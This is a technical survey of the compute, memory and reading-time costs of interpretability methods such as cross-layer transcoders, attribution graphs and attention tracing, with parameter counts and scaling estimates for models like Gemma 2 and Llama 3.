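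The method treats each feature as a component and the difference between an activation and its reconstruction as an extra component, called an error node. Plain attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients with ten points, which was practical on such a small model.

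Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 feature and error nodes explained most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison is biased towards the features, because each error node is a whole vector and can carry anything the dictionary missed. Performance fell sharply when they removed the residual stream's error nodes. They named dictionary training as the main bottleneck for larger models.

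*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim research report, notes that the original method had been scaled to Gemma 2 2B but would need 126 dictionaries to fully cover the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B and 240 for an 80-layer Llama model. The report instead uses four dictionaries, placed about ten layers apart in the residual stream, and trains a mask for each task to select the features. This can work because all the information that later layers use must pass through the residual stream. One circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features and no error nodes.

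With only four dictionaries, a researcher can see what information the model carries past each point, but not which layer computed it. Names in the indirect-object task also need separate features in all four dictionaries, even if the layers in between don't change them. This made the circuit for that task large and hard to analyse.

### Counting the parameters

Suppose a model has L layers with MLPs and a width of h, and each layer gets F features. Every encoder or decoder matrix then has F × h parameters. Per-layer transcoders need L encoders and L decoders. In a cross-layer transcoder, the first layer's features need L decoders, the second layer's need L − 1, and so on:

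decoders = L + (L − 1) + … + 1 = L(L + 1)/2

A cross-layer transcoder has (L + 1)/2 times as many decoders as a set of per-layer transcoders, where L is the number of layers with an MLP. Anthropic's 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer, so L is 17 and the cross-layer version has 153 decoders instead of 17, or nine times as many. The number of encoders stays the same, so the total parameter count rises by a factor of (L + 3)/4, which is five for this model.

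The table applies this count to four cross-layer transcoders. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained the Llama-3.2-1B transcoder in *CLT-Forge*, and Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the Qwen3-8B transcoder in *Cross-Layer TopK*. The two Gemma 2 transcoders have the sizes for which Ameisen and colleagues estimate training costs.

| Model | Features in total | Per-layer transcoders, parameters | Cross-layer transcoder, parameters | Cross-layer size relative to the model |
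|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.05 million | 4.3 billion | 20 billion | 17 times |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 9.2 billion | 67 billion | 26 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.18 million | 9.7 billion | 94 billion | 11 times |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 36 billion | 403 billion | 44 times |

If a model's width grows in proportion to its depth, and the number of features per layer grows in proportion to its width, per-layer transcoders grow in proportion to the model's parameter count. Cross-layer transcoders grow as the 4/3 power of that count, so a model with ten times the parameters needs a cross-layer transcoder 22 times as large.

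### Compute for training

The rule of 6 operations per parameter per token also works for dictionaries. For Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary with 67 billion parameters trained on 1 billion tokens takes about 4.0 × 10^20 operations by this rule. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 3.8 × 10^20, or roughly 210 hours on one H100 running at half its theoretical speed. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimate 6.9 × 10^21 operations, or about 3,844 H100-hours. The larger model has about 3.5 times the parameters, but its dictionary takes 18 times the compute because it has more features, a greater width and more decoders per feature, and trains on more tokens.

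These are estimates for planned runs. Anthropic's own largest runs used about 3 billion tokens for the 18-layer model and 16 billion for Haiku. Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's width or number of layers, so the same calculation isn't possible for that model.

With 10 million features each, the cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and the per-layer transcoders 0.37. This score measures how much of a graph's influence on the output runs through features instead of errors. The cross-layer transcoder also had a shorter average path from input to output, at 2.3 steps compared with 3.7. But with the same number of features, it has about five times as many parameters. When Ameisen and colleagues gave both the same training compute, the cross-layer version did better on some measures and about as well on others. It needs fewer features to perform equally well, which makes up for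 the extra decoders. They conclude that it uses compute at least as efficiently, but accept that another group might find per-layer transcoders easier to implement or less compute-intensive.

Most of the decoder's arithmetic is avoidable, because a feature with a value of zero adds nothing to the output. Sparse decoding skips these features. Ameisen and colleagues hadn't implemented it, but expected it to reduce the number of operations by a factor of up to L/2. Zhuo and colleagues measured a smaller gain on Qwen3-8B, where each training step ran 2.9 times faster.

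Failed runs add to the total compute. JumpReLU controls the number of active features only indirectly, through a penalty, so a researcher has to train repeatedly to find the right setting. In Zhuo and colleagues' test, JumpReLU ended up with 452 active features per token, and 41% of all features were dead, meaning that they had stopped activating. Their own method keeps exactly 360 features active per token and learns during training how to divide them among the layers. It left 3% of features dead and had a lower reconstruction error (27% versus 32%).

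### Gemma Scope and its successor

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports the compute for a much larger project. Google DeepMind trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders, with over 30 million features, on every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. Each was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used over 20% of the training compute of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is about 6 × 10^22 operations, or about 35,000 H100-hours at half of peak speed.

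Training a single dictionary takes much less compute than training the full set. One with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so 8 billion tokens would take about a day. The total is large because the project trained dictionaries at three places in every layer, with several levels of sparsity at each.

Running Gemma 2 9B on 8 billion tokens takes about 1.5 × 10^20 operations, three times as many as training one such dictionary on the resulting activations. Lieberum and colleagues avoided running the model again for every dictionary by storing the activations, which took about 100 tebibytes for one place in one layer and about 20 pebibytes (22 million gigabytes) overall. They calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. For a large cross-layer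 transcoder, however, generating the activations adds only about 1% to the training compute in the Gemma 2 2B estimate.

Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, covers all sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data, five times as much as the first Gemma Scope, and trained over 1 trillion parameters, according to the announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025). The technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025), describes cross-layer transcoders only for the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter models. With sparse decoding, the number of operations in these transcoders grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square, but the number of parameters still grows with the square.

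To save training time, McDougall and colleagues built each cross-layer transcoder from dictionaries they had already trained on single layers. They worked through the layers in order and skipped later features that closely matched earlier ones. They then started training with many active features per token and gradually reduced the number over 50,000 steps.

### CLT-Forge

Anthropic hasn't released its training code, and Draye and colleagues published CLT-Forge in March 2026 as an open alternative. It uses separate methods to reduce storage, arithmetic and memory use.

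It saves each activation as an 8-bit integer with a scale factor for the layer, then compresses the files. Draye and colleagues say that this reduced the data for Llama-3.2-1B from about 20 terabytes to 4, but they also give the maximum reduction as 3.6-fold, which would leave about 5.6 terabytes. The 8-bit version introduces a substantial reconstruction error, 12.5%, into the data that the dictionary learns to reproduce.

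To reduce arithmetic, the program looks up only the decoder vectors of active features and adds them together. Lookup is slower per feature than a large matrix multiplication, so it saves time only when few features are active. The threshold was about 100 active features per token for a dictionary with 32 features per unit of width, and about 20 for one with 8. The Llama run fell below 100 a third of the way through training. The program switches to lookup automatically.

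Sharding splits the dictionary across processors because training it takes more memory than one processor has. The 20 billion parameters take 41 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the gradients and running averages that training also stores push the total past the 80 gigabytes on one H100. Ordinary data parallelism doesn't help enough, because every processor keeps a full copy of the dictionary and works on different text. In CLT-Forge, each processor keeps only some of the features and works on the same tokens as the others, and the program adds up their partial outputs, which requires a lot of communication. According to Ameisen and colleagues, a cross-layer transcoder needs L times as much network bandwidth per processor as per-layer transcoders do.

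With these methods, training 65,536 features for each of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. The dictionaries for this model and GPT-2 explained about 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs.

The rule of 6 predicts only about 21 GPU-hours for the Llama run if the GPUs work at half their theoretical speed, even without sparse decoding. The actual run took more than six times as long, perhaps because the GPUs spent much of the time loading and exchanging data. A group using open software will therefore probably need several times the hours that Ameisen and colleagues estimate.

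### Spreading the cost over prompts

A researcher trains a dictionary once and can then use it on any prompt, so the training compute per prompt is the total divided by the number of prompts studied. The table uses Ameisen and colleagues' two estimates. Each prompt also needs further compute for its own attribution graph.

| Prompts studied | Gemma 2 2B, H100 time per prompt | Gemma 2 9B, H100 time per prompt |
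|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 hours | 3,844 hours |
| 100 | 2.1 hours | 38 hours |
| 10,000 | 76 seconds | 23 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8 seconds | 14 seconds |

A group studying 100 prompts in Gemma 2 2B would need about 1,400 GPU-hours to train a dictionary, instead of 210, if its software were as slow as that used in the CLT-Forge run. Three attempts to find the right sparsity would take about 4,200 GPU-hours, or 42 per prompt. If other researchers used the published dictionary on another 9,900 prompts, the average would fall to about 25 GPU-minutes per prompt.

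Whether training a dictionary is worthwhile depends on the alternative. Exact patching of every neuron in Gemma 2 2B at every position of a 14-token prompt takes about 2.4 × 10^17 operations per prompt pair, so the training estimate of 3.8 × 10^20 operations equals the compute for about 1,600 pairs. Edge Pruning took about 1,120 GPU-hours to find one circuit in CodeLlama-13B, and the training estimate for Gemma 2 9B equals the compute for three or four such circuits. Attribution patching scores every neuron with the compute of about four forward passes. Training a dictionary never uses less compute than that, however many prompts are studied, so the reason to train one has to be that its features are easier to interpret.

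A dictionary is also specific to one set of model weights, so a new model needs a new dictionary. If the same model is trained further, its existing dictionary can be fine-tuned instead of replaced. McDougall and colleagues sped up dictionary training for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by fine-tuning the base models' dictionaries.

Recent evidence suggests that neurons can replace dictionary features more often than researchers had assumed. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders and found that many features closely match single neurons. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these features made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary but accounted for 58% to 83% of all activations. They were also the only features that reliably reappeared when training started from a different random initialization.

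Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a small linear correction to the output. The resulting model matched the original model's next-token probabilities more closely than one built from transcoders, although it reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons performed clearly worse than both kinds of transcoder, but they did not use such a correction.

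Transcoders kept a large advantage on narrow concepts. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the chosen transcoder feature activated most strongly on the right phrase 76% of the time, while neurons almost never did. Neurons also became harder to interpret at weaker activations. A group with only a few prompts could reasonably start with neurons and train a dictionary if the behaviour depends on concepts that no single neuron represents.

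## What an attribution graph costs for each prompt

A feature dictionary lists concepts that a model may use, and an attribution graph shows how they combine on a particular prompt. The graph's nodes are mostly active features, and each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. Every prompt needs a new graph, which someone then has to read. On short prompts, reading the graph takes much longer than computing it.

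### From a prompt to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues trace effects through a modified copy of the model, made for one prompt:

1. Run the original model and save its attention weights, normalisation factors and MLP outputs.
2. Run the dictionary's encoder to find the active features at each layer and token.
3. In the copy, replace each MLP output with the features' reconstruction plus an error term for whatever they miss.
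4. Hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their saved values.
5. Run one backward pass from each target node to get all its incoming edges. The targets are the active features and the most likely next tokens.

The error terms make the copy's activations and logits match the original's exactly on this prompt. Each error term also becomes a node, alongside the features, input tokens and output logits. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the dictionary doesn't account for what produced it.

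The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge(s → t) = a(s) × Σ over layers ℓ of [ decoder(s, ℓ) · J(ℓ) · encoder(t) ]

Here a(s) is the source's activation, decoder(s, ℓ) is the vector it writes at layer ℓ, and encoder(t) is the direction that activates the target. The matrix J(ℓ) maps a vector at the source's token and layer ℓ to the resulting vector at the target's token and layer, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The sum covers every layer the source writes to before the target reads.

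These effects are linear because the copy has no nonlinear step between source and target. The features replace the MLPs, and freezing turns softmax and normalisation into multiplication by constants. The only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold that determines whether the target activates, so the edges add up to the target's value before that threshold.

For example, if a source has an activation of 2, and the vectors it writes at two layers reach the target with weights of 0.5 and 0.1, the edge from source to target is 2 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 1.2. If the target also gets −0.4 from another feature, 0.3 from a token and 0.2 from an error node, its total input is 1.3. Computing an edge doesn't require a corrupted prompt, because the baseline is a source activation of zero.

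### Counting the backward passes

Building an attribution graph is like repeating attribution patching for every active feature, with that feature as the metric. Each target needs its own backward pass, which gives the target's gradient at every earlier layer and token. The program then multiplies each gradient by what the active features add at that layer and token.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for this method. Its PyPI documentation for version 0.5.0 gives default limits of 7,500 feature nodes and 10 output logits, with 256 targets per batch. At those limits, a graph takes 31 batched backward passes, 30 for the features and one for the logits. Without batching, it would take 7,510 backward passes, compared with one for attribution patching.

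If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, the graph takes the equivalent of about 15,000 forward passes, compared with 4 for attribution patching. This probably overstates the compute by a wide margin. The gradient stops at the MLP outputs and the attention weights, so it flows only through the attention heads' value and output matrices. In the standard transformer shape used earlier, these hold 2h² of each layer's 12h² parameters. A backward pass through them takes about a sixth of the compute of a forward pass, which makes the total about 1,250 forward passes.

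That is still roughly 300 times the compute of attribution patching, but the graph shows how features activate one another as well as how they affect the output. Ablating the 7,500 features one at a time would take 7,500 forward passes and measure only their total effects.

Many prompts need fewer passes. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports 600 to 5,000 features in Gemma-2-2B graphs for short factual prompts, which would take 3 to 20 batches. When a graph would be too large, Ameisen and colleagues start from the output and repeatedly trace back from the most influential features found so far, treating unexplored features as errors, until they reach a chosen number of nodes. Longer prompts reach this limit sooner because the number of active features grows with the number of tokens.

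### Memory and running time

The program stores the edges in a matrix with a row and a column for every node. For a 14-token prompt in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the default limits give

7,500 features + 364 errors + 14 tokens + 10 logits = 7,888 nodes

The matrix has about 62 million entries and takes up 250 megabytes at four bytes per entry. This is small for a modern graphics processor, but the matrix's size grows with the square of the number of nodes, so a graph with 75,000 features would need over 22 gigabytes.

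The dictionary takes up far more memory. A cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features for Gemma-2-2B has about 84 billion parameters, or 167 gigabytes at two bytes each. Hanna and colleagues' library keeps the decoders on disk by default and loads them only when needed. The decoders of 7,500 active features take up only about 0.5 gigabytes, so the whole job needs little more memory than the model. They recommend at least 15 gigabytes of graphics memory for Gemma-2-2B and up to 40 for larger models, and say that the library can handle models with up to 14 billion parameters. More memory makes tracing faster because it allows larger batches and less offloading, according to the library's PyPI page.

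Neither the library's paper nor its documentation gives running times. The nearest measurement comes from Birardi and Paulo, whose automated procedure took 14 to 24 minutes per prompt on one L4, a fairly modest data-centre processor. That time also covers measuring features on other prompts and grouping them, so it is only an upper limit for generating the graph. They generated their graphs through Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, so some of the computation may have run on other hardware.

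By operation count, the backward passes should take far less time. At the default limits, 1,250 forward-pass equivalents on 14 tokens require about 9 × 10^13 operations, which would take about a tenth of a second at 10^15 operations per second. Processors can't reach that speed on short prompts, and loading decoders from disk adds more time. Generating graphs is still slow enough to restrict research. Ameisen and colleagues used only 260 prompts for their graph evaluation because the graphs took a lot of compute to generate.

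### Pruning by total influence

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, counting every path through the graph:

1. Take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the sum of all edges into the same target. The shares into each node then add up to 1. Call the matrix of shares A.
2. Multiply the shares along each path and add up all the paths: B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
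3. Score each node by its total influence on the output logits, weighted by their probabilities.
4. Keep the highest-scoring nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence.
5. Score each remaining edge by its share multiplied by its target's influence, and keep the top edges until they account for 98%.

If an output logit gets 75% of its input from a feature, and that feature gets 50% of its input from a token, the token's influence on the logit along that path is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

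Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling, but the score then doesn't show whether a node helps or hinders the answer overall. On 20 prompts, total influence predicted the effect of ablating a feature better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did.

By default, pruning reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. The table shows the trade-off between graph size and completeness for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from tokens and retained features rather than from errors or pruned nodes. Influential nodes are given more weight.

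| Influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

This prompt gives an unusually small graph. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

### Testing a hypothesis

The graph describes the modified copy, so researchers have to check any explanation against the original model. In one test, Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". The researchers multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set features for California to 10 times their usual values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

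Each such test takes at most one forward pass. A researcher who tries ten groups of features at five strengths over ten ranges of layers runs 500 passes, which take less compute than building a graph at the default limits.

Passing these tests supports the direction of the main effects but gives little evidence about the size of individual edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention frozen during their interventions, so the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost guaranteed to match the edge, and the more informative test is whether the change then spreads to later features and the output as the graph predicts. They also usually change whole groups of features, try several layer ranges and report the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the answer, so they use negative multiples.

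### Two hours of reading

To read a graph, a researcher looks at texts that activate each feature, labels the feature and groups features that play the same role into "supernodes". For a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues merged the three features. They tried several automatic clustering methods, but none could produce all the groups they needed.

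Birardi and Paulo write that an experienced circuit tracer needs about two hours per prompt. Their source is a 2025 Neuronpedia video panel with Lindsey, Ameisen, McGrath and Nanda, who all work on these methods, so the figure is an informal estimate rather than a timed measurement. It may not hold for beginners or more complicated prompts.

At two hours per prompt, reading graphs for 100 prompts takes 200 hours, or five working weeks. Training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-2B takes an estimated 210 GPU-hours, so a study of that model with more than about 105 prompts would need more hours of reading than GPU-hours of training.

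*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 companion paper, reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. If every graph took two hours to read, a researcher would spend about eight hours for each useful one, though they would presumably abandon some of the others early. Explaining a whole task takes longer because, according to Hanna and colleagues, researchers don't yet know how to combine graphs for separate prompts into one mechanism.

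### Automating the labels

Birardi and Paulo try to replace the manual grouping with a method called probe prompting. A language model picks out the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five related prompts about them. The method then measures where each feature activates on these prompts and uses fixed rules to assign it a role and a label. For example, a feature that always peaks on "Texas" gets the label "Texas", while a later-layer feature that peaks on words just before "Austin" gets "Say (Austin)". Features with the same role and label form a supernode.

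On the Dallas prompt, the automatic method grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, and the resulting graph had a completeness of 0.83. A published human annotation had a lower completeness of 0.70 but used only 21 features in five supernodes.

To test the labels, Birardi and Paulo suppressed features for one state, amplified those for Texas, and checked whether the model answered "Austin". It did for 40 of the other 49 states with automatic labels and for 38 with human labels. It did for none with random features, and for at most six with features chosen by influence alone. The comparison with human work was only partial, because only the Texas features had human labels and the features to suppress came from the automatic method in both cases.

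Swaps worked for 73% of pairs of states, 78% of pairs of book characters, 42% of pairs of products and 19% of pairs of paintings. These figures count the best result for each pair after trying several combinations of features and searching for the right strength. All prompts needed two factual steps, and all tests used Gemma-2-2B.

Processing takes 14 to 24 minutes, less than the two hours of reading. Most of the processing time may be avoidable, since one forward pass over a probe prompt can provide the activations of all the features. But a successful swap shows only that a group of features can change the answer. A researcher still has to work out from the graph's edges how the model reached its original answer.

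### Where the copy differs from the model

Without the error terms, the dictionary is a rather poor substitute for the MLPs. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in their 18-layer model and let attention run normally, the most likely next token matched the original model's on about 50% of prompts. The test left out many easy tokens because they had excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or was at least 80% confident about.

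Attribution graphs use the copy with error terms, which always gives the same output as the original model. The error terms guarantee this match, so it doesn't show that the copy works in the same way. The copy has been compared to a Taylor approximation, which holds only locally.

They tested this by making the same change in both models and comparing how the activations responded. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew over later layers, especially in the size of the response, so graphs are more reliable for nearby effects than for long chains. In another test, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and found that the graphs' influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects on other features.

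Errors can also hide the mechanism completely. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled capitals and misspellings, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

The graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. In Haiku, for example, features for known people suppress features for "can't answer". To find out why the model attempted an answer, a researcher has to add the suppressed features by hand, perhaps after comparing the prompt with one about an invented person. That comparison requires running the model and the dictionary on a second prompt.

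### Explaining attention

A graph built with frozen attention shows what information a head moves but not why the head attends to a particular token. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer but doesn't explain why the model attended to that token. They found many cases in which this limitation made the graphs essentially useless.

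Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by breaking attention scores down into pairs of features. Before softmax, a head's score is a product of the residual streams at two tokens. If each stream is a sum of features, then

score = Σ over i and j of [ a(i) × a(j) × v(i) · W · v(j) ] + terms for biases and errors

where i runs over the features at the token that is attending, j over those at the token it attends to, v is a feature's vector and W is the head's fixed matrix for comparing them. On the Sally prompt, important pairs matched features for the name of an aunt or uncle at both tokens. Suppressing those features at "Sally", within 3% to 10% of the heads, made the model suggest generic aunts' names instead.

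With 100 active features per token, each attention head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of tokens. A model with 144 heads would have about 150 million feature pairs on a 14-token prompt. Kamath and colleagues narrow the search by first calculating how much each head contributes to the edge they want to explain.

Calculating this requires a different kind of graph. An ordinary edge can pass through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 12 heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer, five layers allow 13⁵, or about 371,000, combinations. Kamath and colleagues avoid this growth by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers.

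They don't report the extra compute. For Gemma-2-2B, autoencoders with 2 million features in total would have about 9.2 billion parameters, the same as per-layer transcoders of that size. Training them on 1 billion tokens should take about 30 H100-hours at the efficiency Ameisen and colleagues assume. That is much less than the 210 H100-hours needed to train a cross-layer transcoder, but a group that already has a cross-layer transcoder would need to train the autoencoders as well.

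The new graphs also lose some accuracy, because their edges pass through the original MLPs and are no longer linear. The method explains attention scores but doesn't directly explain the final attention weights, which depend on how the tokens' scores compare. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, it showed that heads attended to features marking "1945" as correct, but much of how the model had identified the correct answer was still lost in error nodes.

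### Deep circuits that look shallow

A cross-layer transcoder can give the right outputs while leaving out a step of the computation. A small network built by hand shows how. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer computes

ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1), ReLU(c − d − 1), ReLU(d − c − 1)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer adds these up, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU again, which gives 1 for true and 0 for false.

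Only four of the 16 possible inputs give "true". A cross-layer transcoder can detect each of the four with a separate first-layer feature and write the answer directly to the second layer's output. In a training experiment on this network, the transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its graph would show a single step from input to answer, although the network takes two. A per-layer transcoder can't do this because its first-layer features can't write to the second layer's output.

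The shortcut matters because its outputs can differ from the network's on unfamiliar inputs. For example, with a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the network outputs 1. A feature that detects one of the true cases, such as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), gives 0, and so do the equivalent features for the other three.

The training penalty encourages such shortcuts. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, it depends on the norm of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature writes vectors of equal norm to four layers, this norm is twice what it would be for one layer, because √4 = 2. If four separate features each wrote one of those vectors, their norms would add up to four times the one-layer norm.

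Evidence from real models is less conclusive. In Gemma-2-2B, features in the first two layers account for nearly all the positive edge weight in cross-layer graphs, while per-layer graphs spread it fairly evenly across layers. When the model recites the MIT software licence, the per-layer graph includes general features for lists of verbs, which also affect the output on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph looks more like simple memorisation. Nobody knows the model's true mechanism, so the cross-layer graph could still be correct.

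Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. In their Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph did not show. They argue that merging repeated features also helps, because one missing feature in a long chain can prevent a researcher from tracing the path further back. In their perturbation tests, the two kinds of transcoder matched the direction of the original model's responses about equally well. The per-layer version had a smaller error one layer after the change, but in the largest dictionaries its errors then grew slightly faster. Comparing both graphs for the same prompt could reveal a missing step, but requires a second dictionary and roughly twice as much reading.

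## How cost grows with prompt length and reasoning traces

Most of the calculations so far used sentences of about 14 tokens. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer and often produce thousands of tokens. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) notes that many recent interpretability studies leave anything over 100 tokens to future work.

### Three rates of growth

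Patching every component at every position takes a number of runs proportional to the prompt length T. Each run processes T tokens, so total compute grows as T² as long as multiplying by the weights makes up most of a forward pass. Attention also compares each token with all earlier ones, which adds compute that grows as T² within each run. In Llama 3 8B, attention takes as much compute as multiplying by the weights at about 61,000 tokens. Far beyond that length, the total compute for patching every position grows as T³.

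Attribution patching takes the same few passes at any length, so its compute grows as T at first and as T² once attention dominates.

Building an attribution graph takes one backward pass for each active feature. Ameisen and colleagues report around 100 active features per token, so the number of passes grows linearly with the prompt length T, in tokens, and their total compute grows at least as T². The size of the edge matrix also grows as T².

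The table applies these rules to Llama 3 8B on a processor that sustains 10^15 operations per second, without restarting runs from stored activations. A backward pass for the graph takes about a sixth as many weight multiplications as a forward pass and half as much attention work. The stored values for attribution patching include the attention weights.

| | 20 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
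|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each head at each position: runs | 20,480 | 1.0 million | 31 million |
| Exact patching: time | 7 seconds | 4.6 hours | 8 months |
| Attribution patching: time | 1 millisecond | 0.07 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Attribution patching: stored values | 0.06 GB | 5 GB | 1,900 GB |
| Attribution graph: active features | 2,000 | 100,000 | 3 million |
| Attribution graph: time | 0.1 seconds | 5 minutes | 7 days |
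| Attribution graph: edge matrix | 0.03 GB | 71 GB | 64,000 GB |

On an 80-gigabyte processor, the model's weights leave about 64 gigabytes free. Exact patching fits in that memory at all three lengths, so its constraint is time. The edge matrix fills the free memory at about 950 tokens.

Attribution patching reaches the memory limit at about 5,000 tokens if the program stores every attention weight. FlashAttention raises this to about 23,000 tokens by computing exact attention in blocks without storing the whole pattern. Recomputing each layer's activations during the backward pass makes 30,000 tokens possible.

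Building a real graph takes far longer than expected from these operation counts. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which used Hanna and colleagues' library with a limit of 7,500 features, reports 20 minutes on one H100 for a simple question about an image. At that speed per feature, 100,000 features would take more than four hours. A text prompt with 100 active features per token reaches the 7,500 limit at 75 tokens. With the same limit, a graph can include at most 7.5% of the active features at 1,000 tokens and 0.25% at 30,000 tokens.

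### Pooling positions, or grouping them into spans

The simplest way to save compute is to patch a component at all positions at once, though the researcher then no longer learns where in the text a head matters. Sweeping the heads of Llama 3 8B this way takes 1,026 passes at any prompt length, and the 30,000-token sweep drops from eight months to about 12 minutes.

Pooling can also distort a ranking. An edge that scores +100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* tested this with edge attribution patching on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Adding up the signed scores instead of their absolute values replaced 17% of the top 1% of edges, while rankings from different subsets of the data differed by only 4%. Pooling can also favour an edge with small effects at many positions over one with a large effect at a single position.

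The paper's own method scores edges separately at each position and adds edges between positions. An attention head's output at one token depends on its query there and on the keys and values of that token and all earlier ones. To score one of these edges, the program swaps in the corrupted query, key or value, recomputes the head's output and multiplies the change by the gradient. The number of key and value edges grows with the square of the prompt length. For a 30,000-token prompt, Llama 3 8B would have about 920 billion of them.

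Averaging over prompts of different lengths is also a problem because the fifth token may be a subject in one prompt and a verb in the next. The paper therefore divides prompts into labelled spans. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", "war" fills the subject span, and "Black Plague" could fill the same span in another prompt. The program adds up the token-level scores within each pair of spans, then averages over prompts. Ten spans give at most 55 pairs, however long the prompt is.

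A language model can choose the spans, and it did better when it also received a gradient-based list of the most important tokens. With the list, it separated the last two digits of the starting year from the first two, as human designers had, instead of putting all four in one span. On several tasks, circuits defined over spans matched the full model's answers with far fewer edges than pooled circuits needed.

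Spans make the circuit smaller, but the program still has to score every token-level edge first. Adding signed scores within a span can also bring back some of the cancellation. The biggest restriction for long text is that every prompt must contain the same spans in the same order. This is easy to arrange with sentence templates, but two reasoning traces for the same problem may go through different steps.

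### Sparse attention over long contexts

At 100,000 tokens, the attention pattern of a single head takes up 20 gigabytes. Gemma 3 4B has 272 heads, which makes 5.4 terabytes, although Rosser and colleagues give a total of 3.84. Their method, Stream, searches for the most important parts of each pattern without computing the rest:

1. Group the tokens into blocks, for example of 32 tokens, which is about a sentence.
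2. For each block, divide the text it can attend to into k ranges.
3. Split each range in half, score a sample block from each half, and keep the k halves with the highest scores.
4. Repeat until each range is a single block.
5. Run the model with attention limited to those blocks, and look for the smallest k that leaves the next two output tokens unchanged.

The repeated halving makes time grow as T log T, while memory grows only linearly with T. If k is known, the method needs only one pass, which takes less time than two ordinary passes.

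On reasoning traces of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Stream removed 97% to 99% of attention links and needed 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than the full attention patterns. Much of that reduction probably comes from using one entry for each block of 32 × 32 = 1,024 token pairs. In a test with a fact hidden in up to 20,000 tokens of text, Stream removed 90% to 96% of the links in Gemma 3 1B and kept the path from the fact to the answer.

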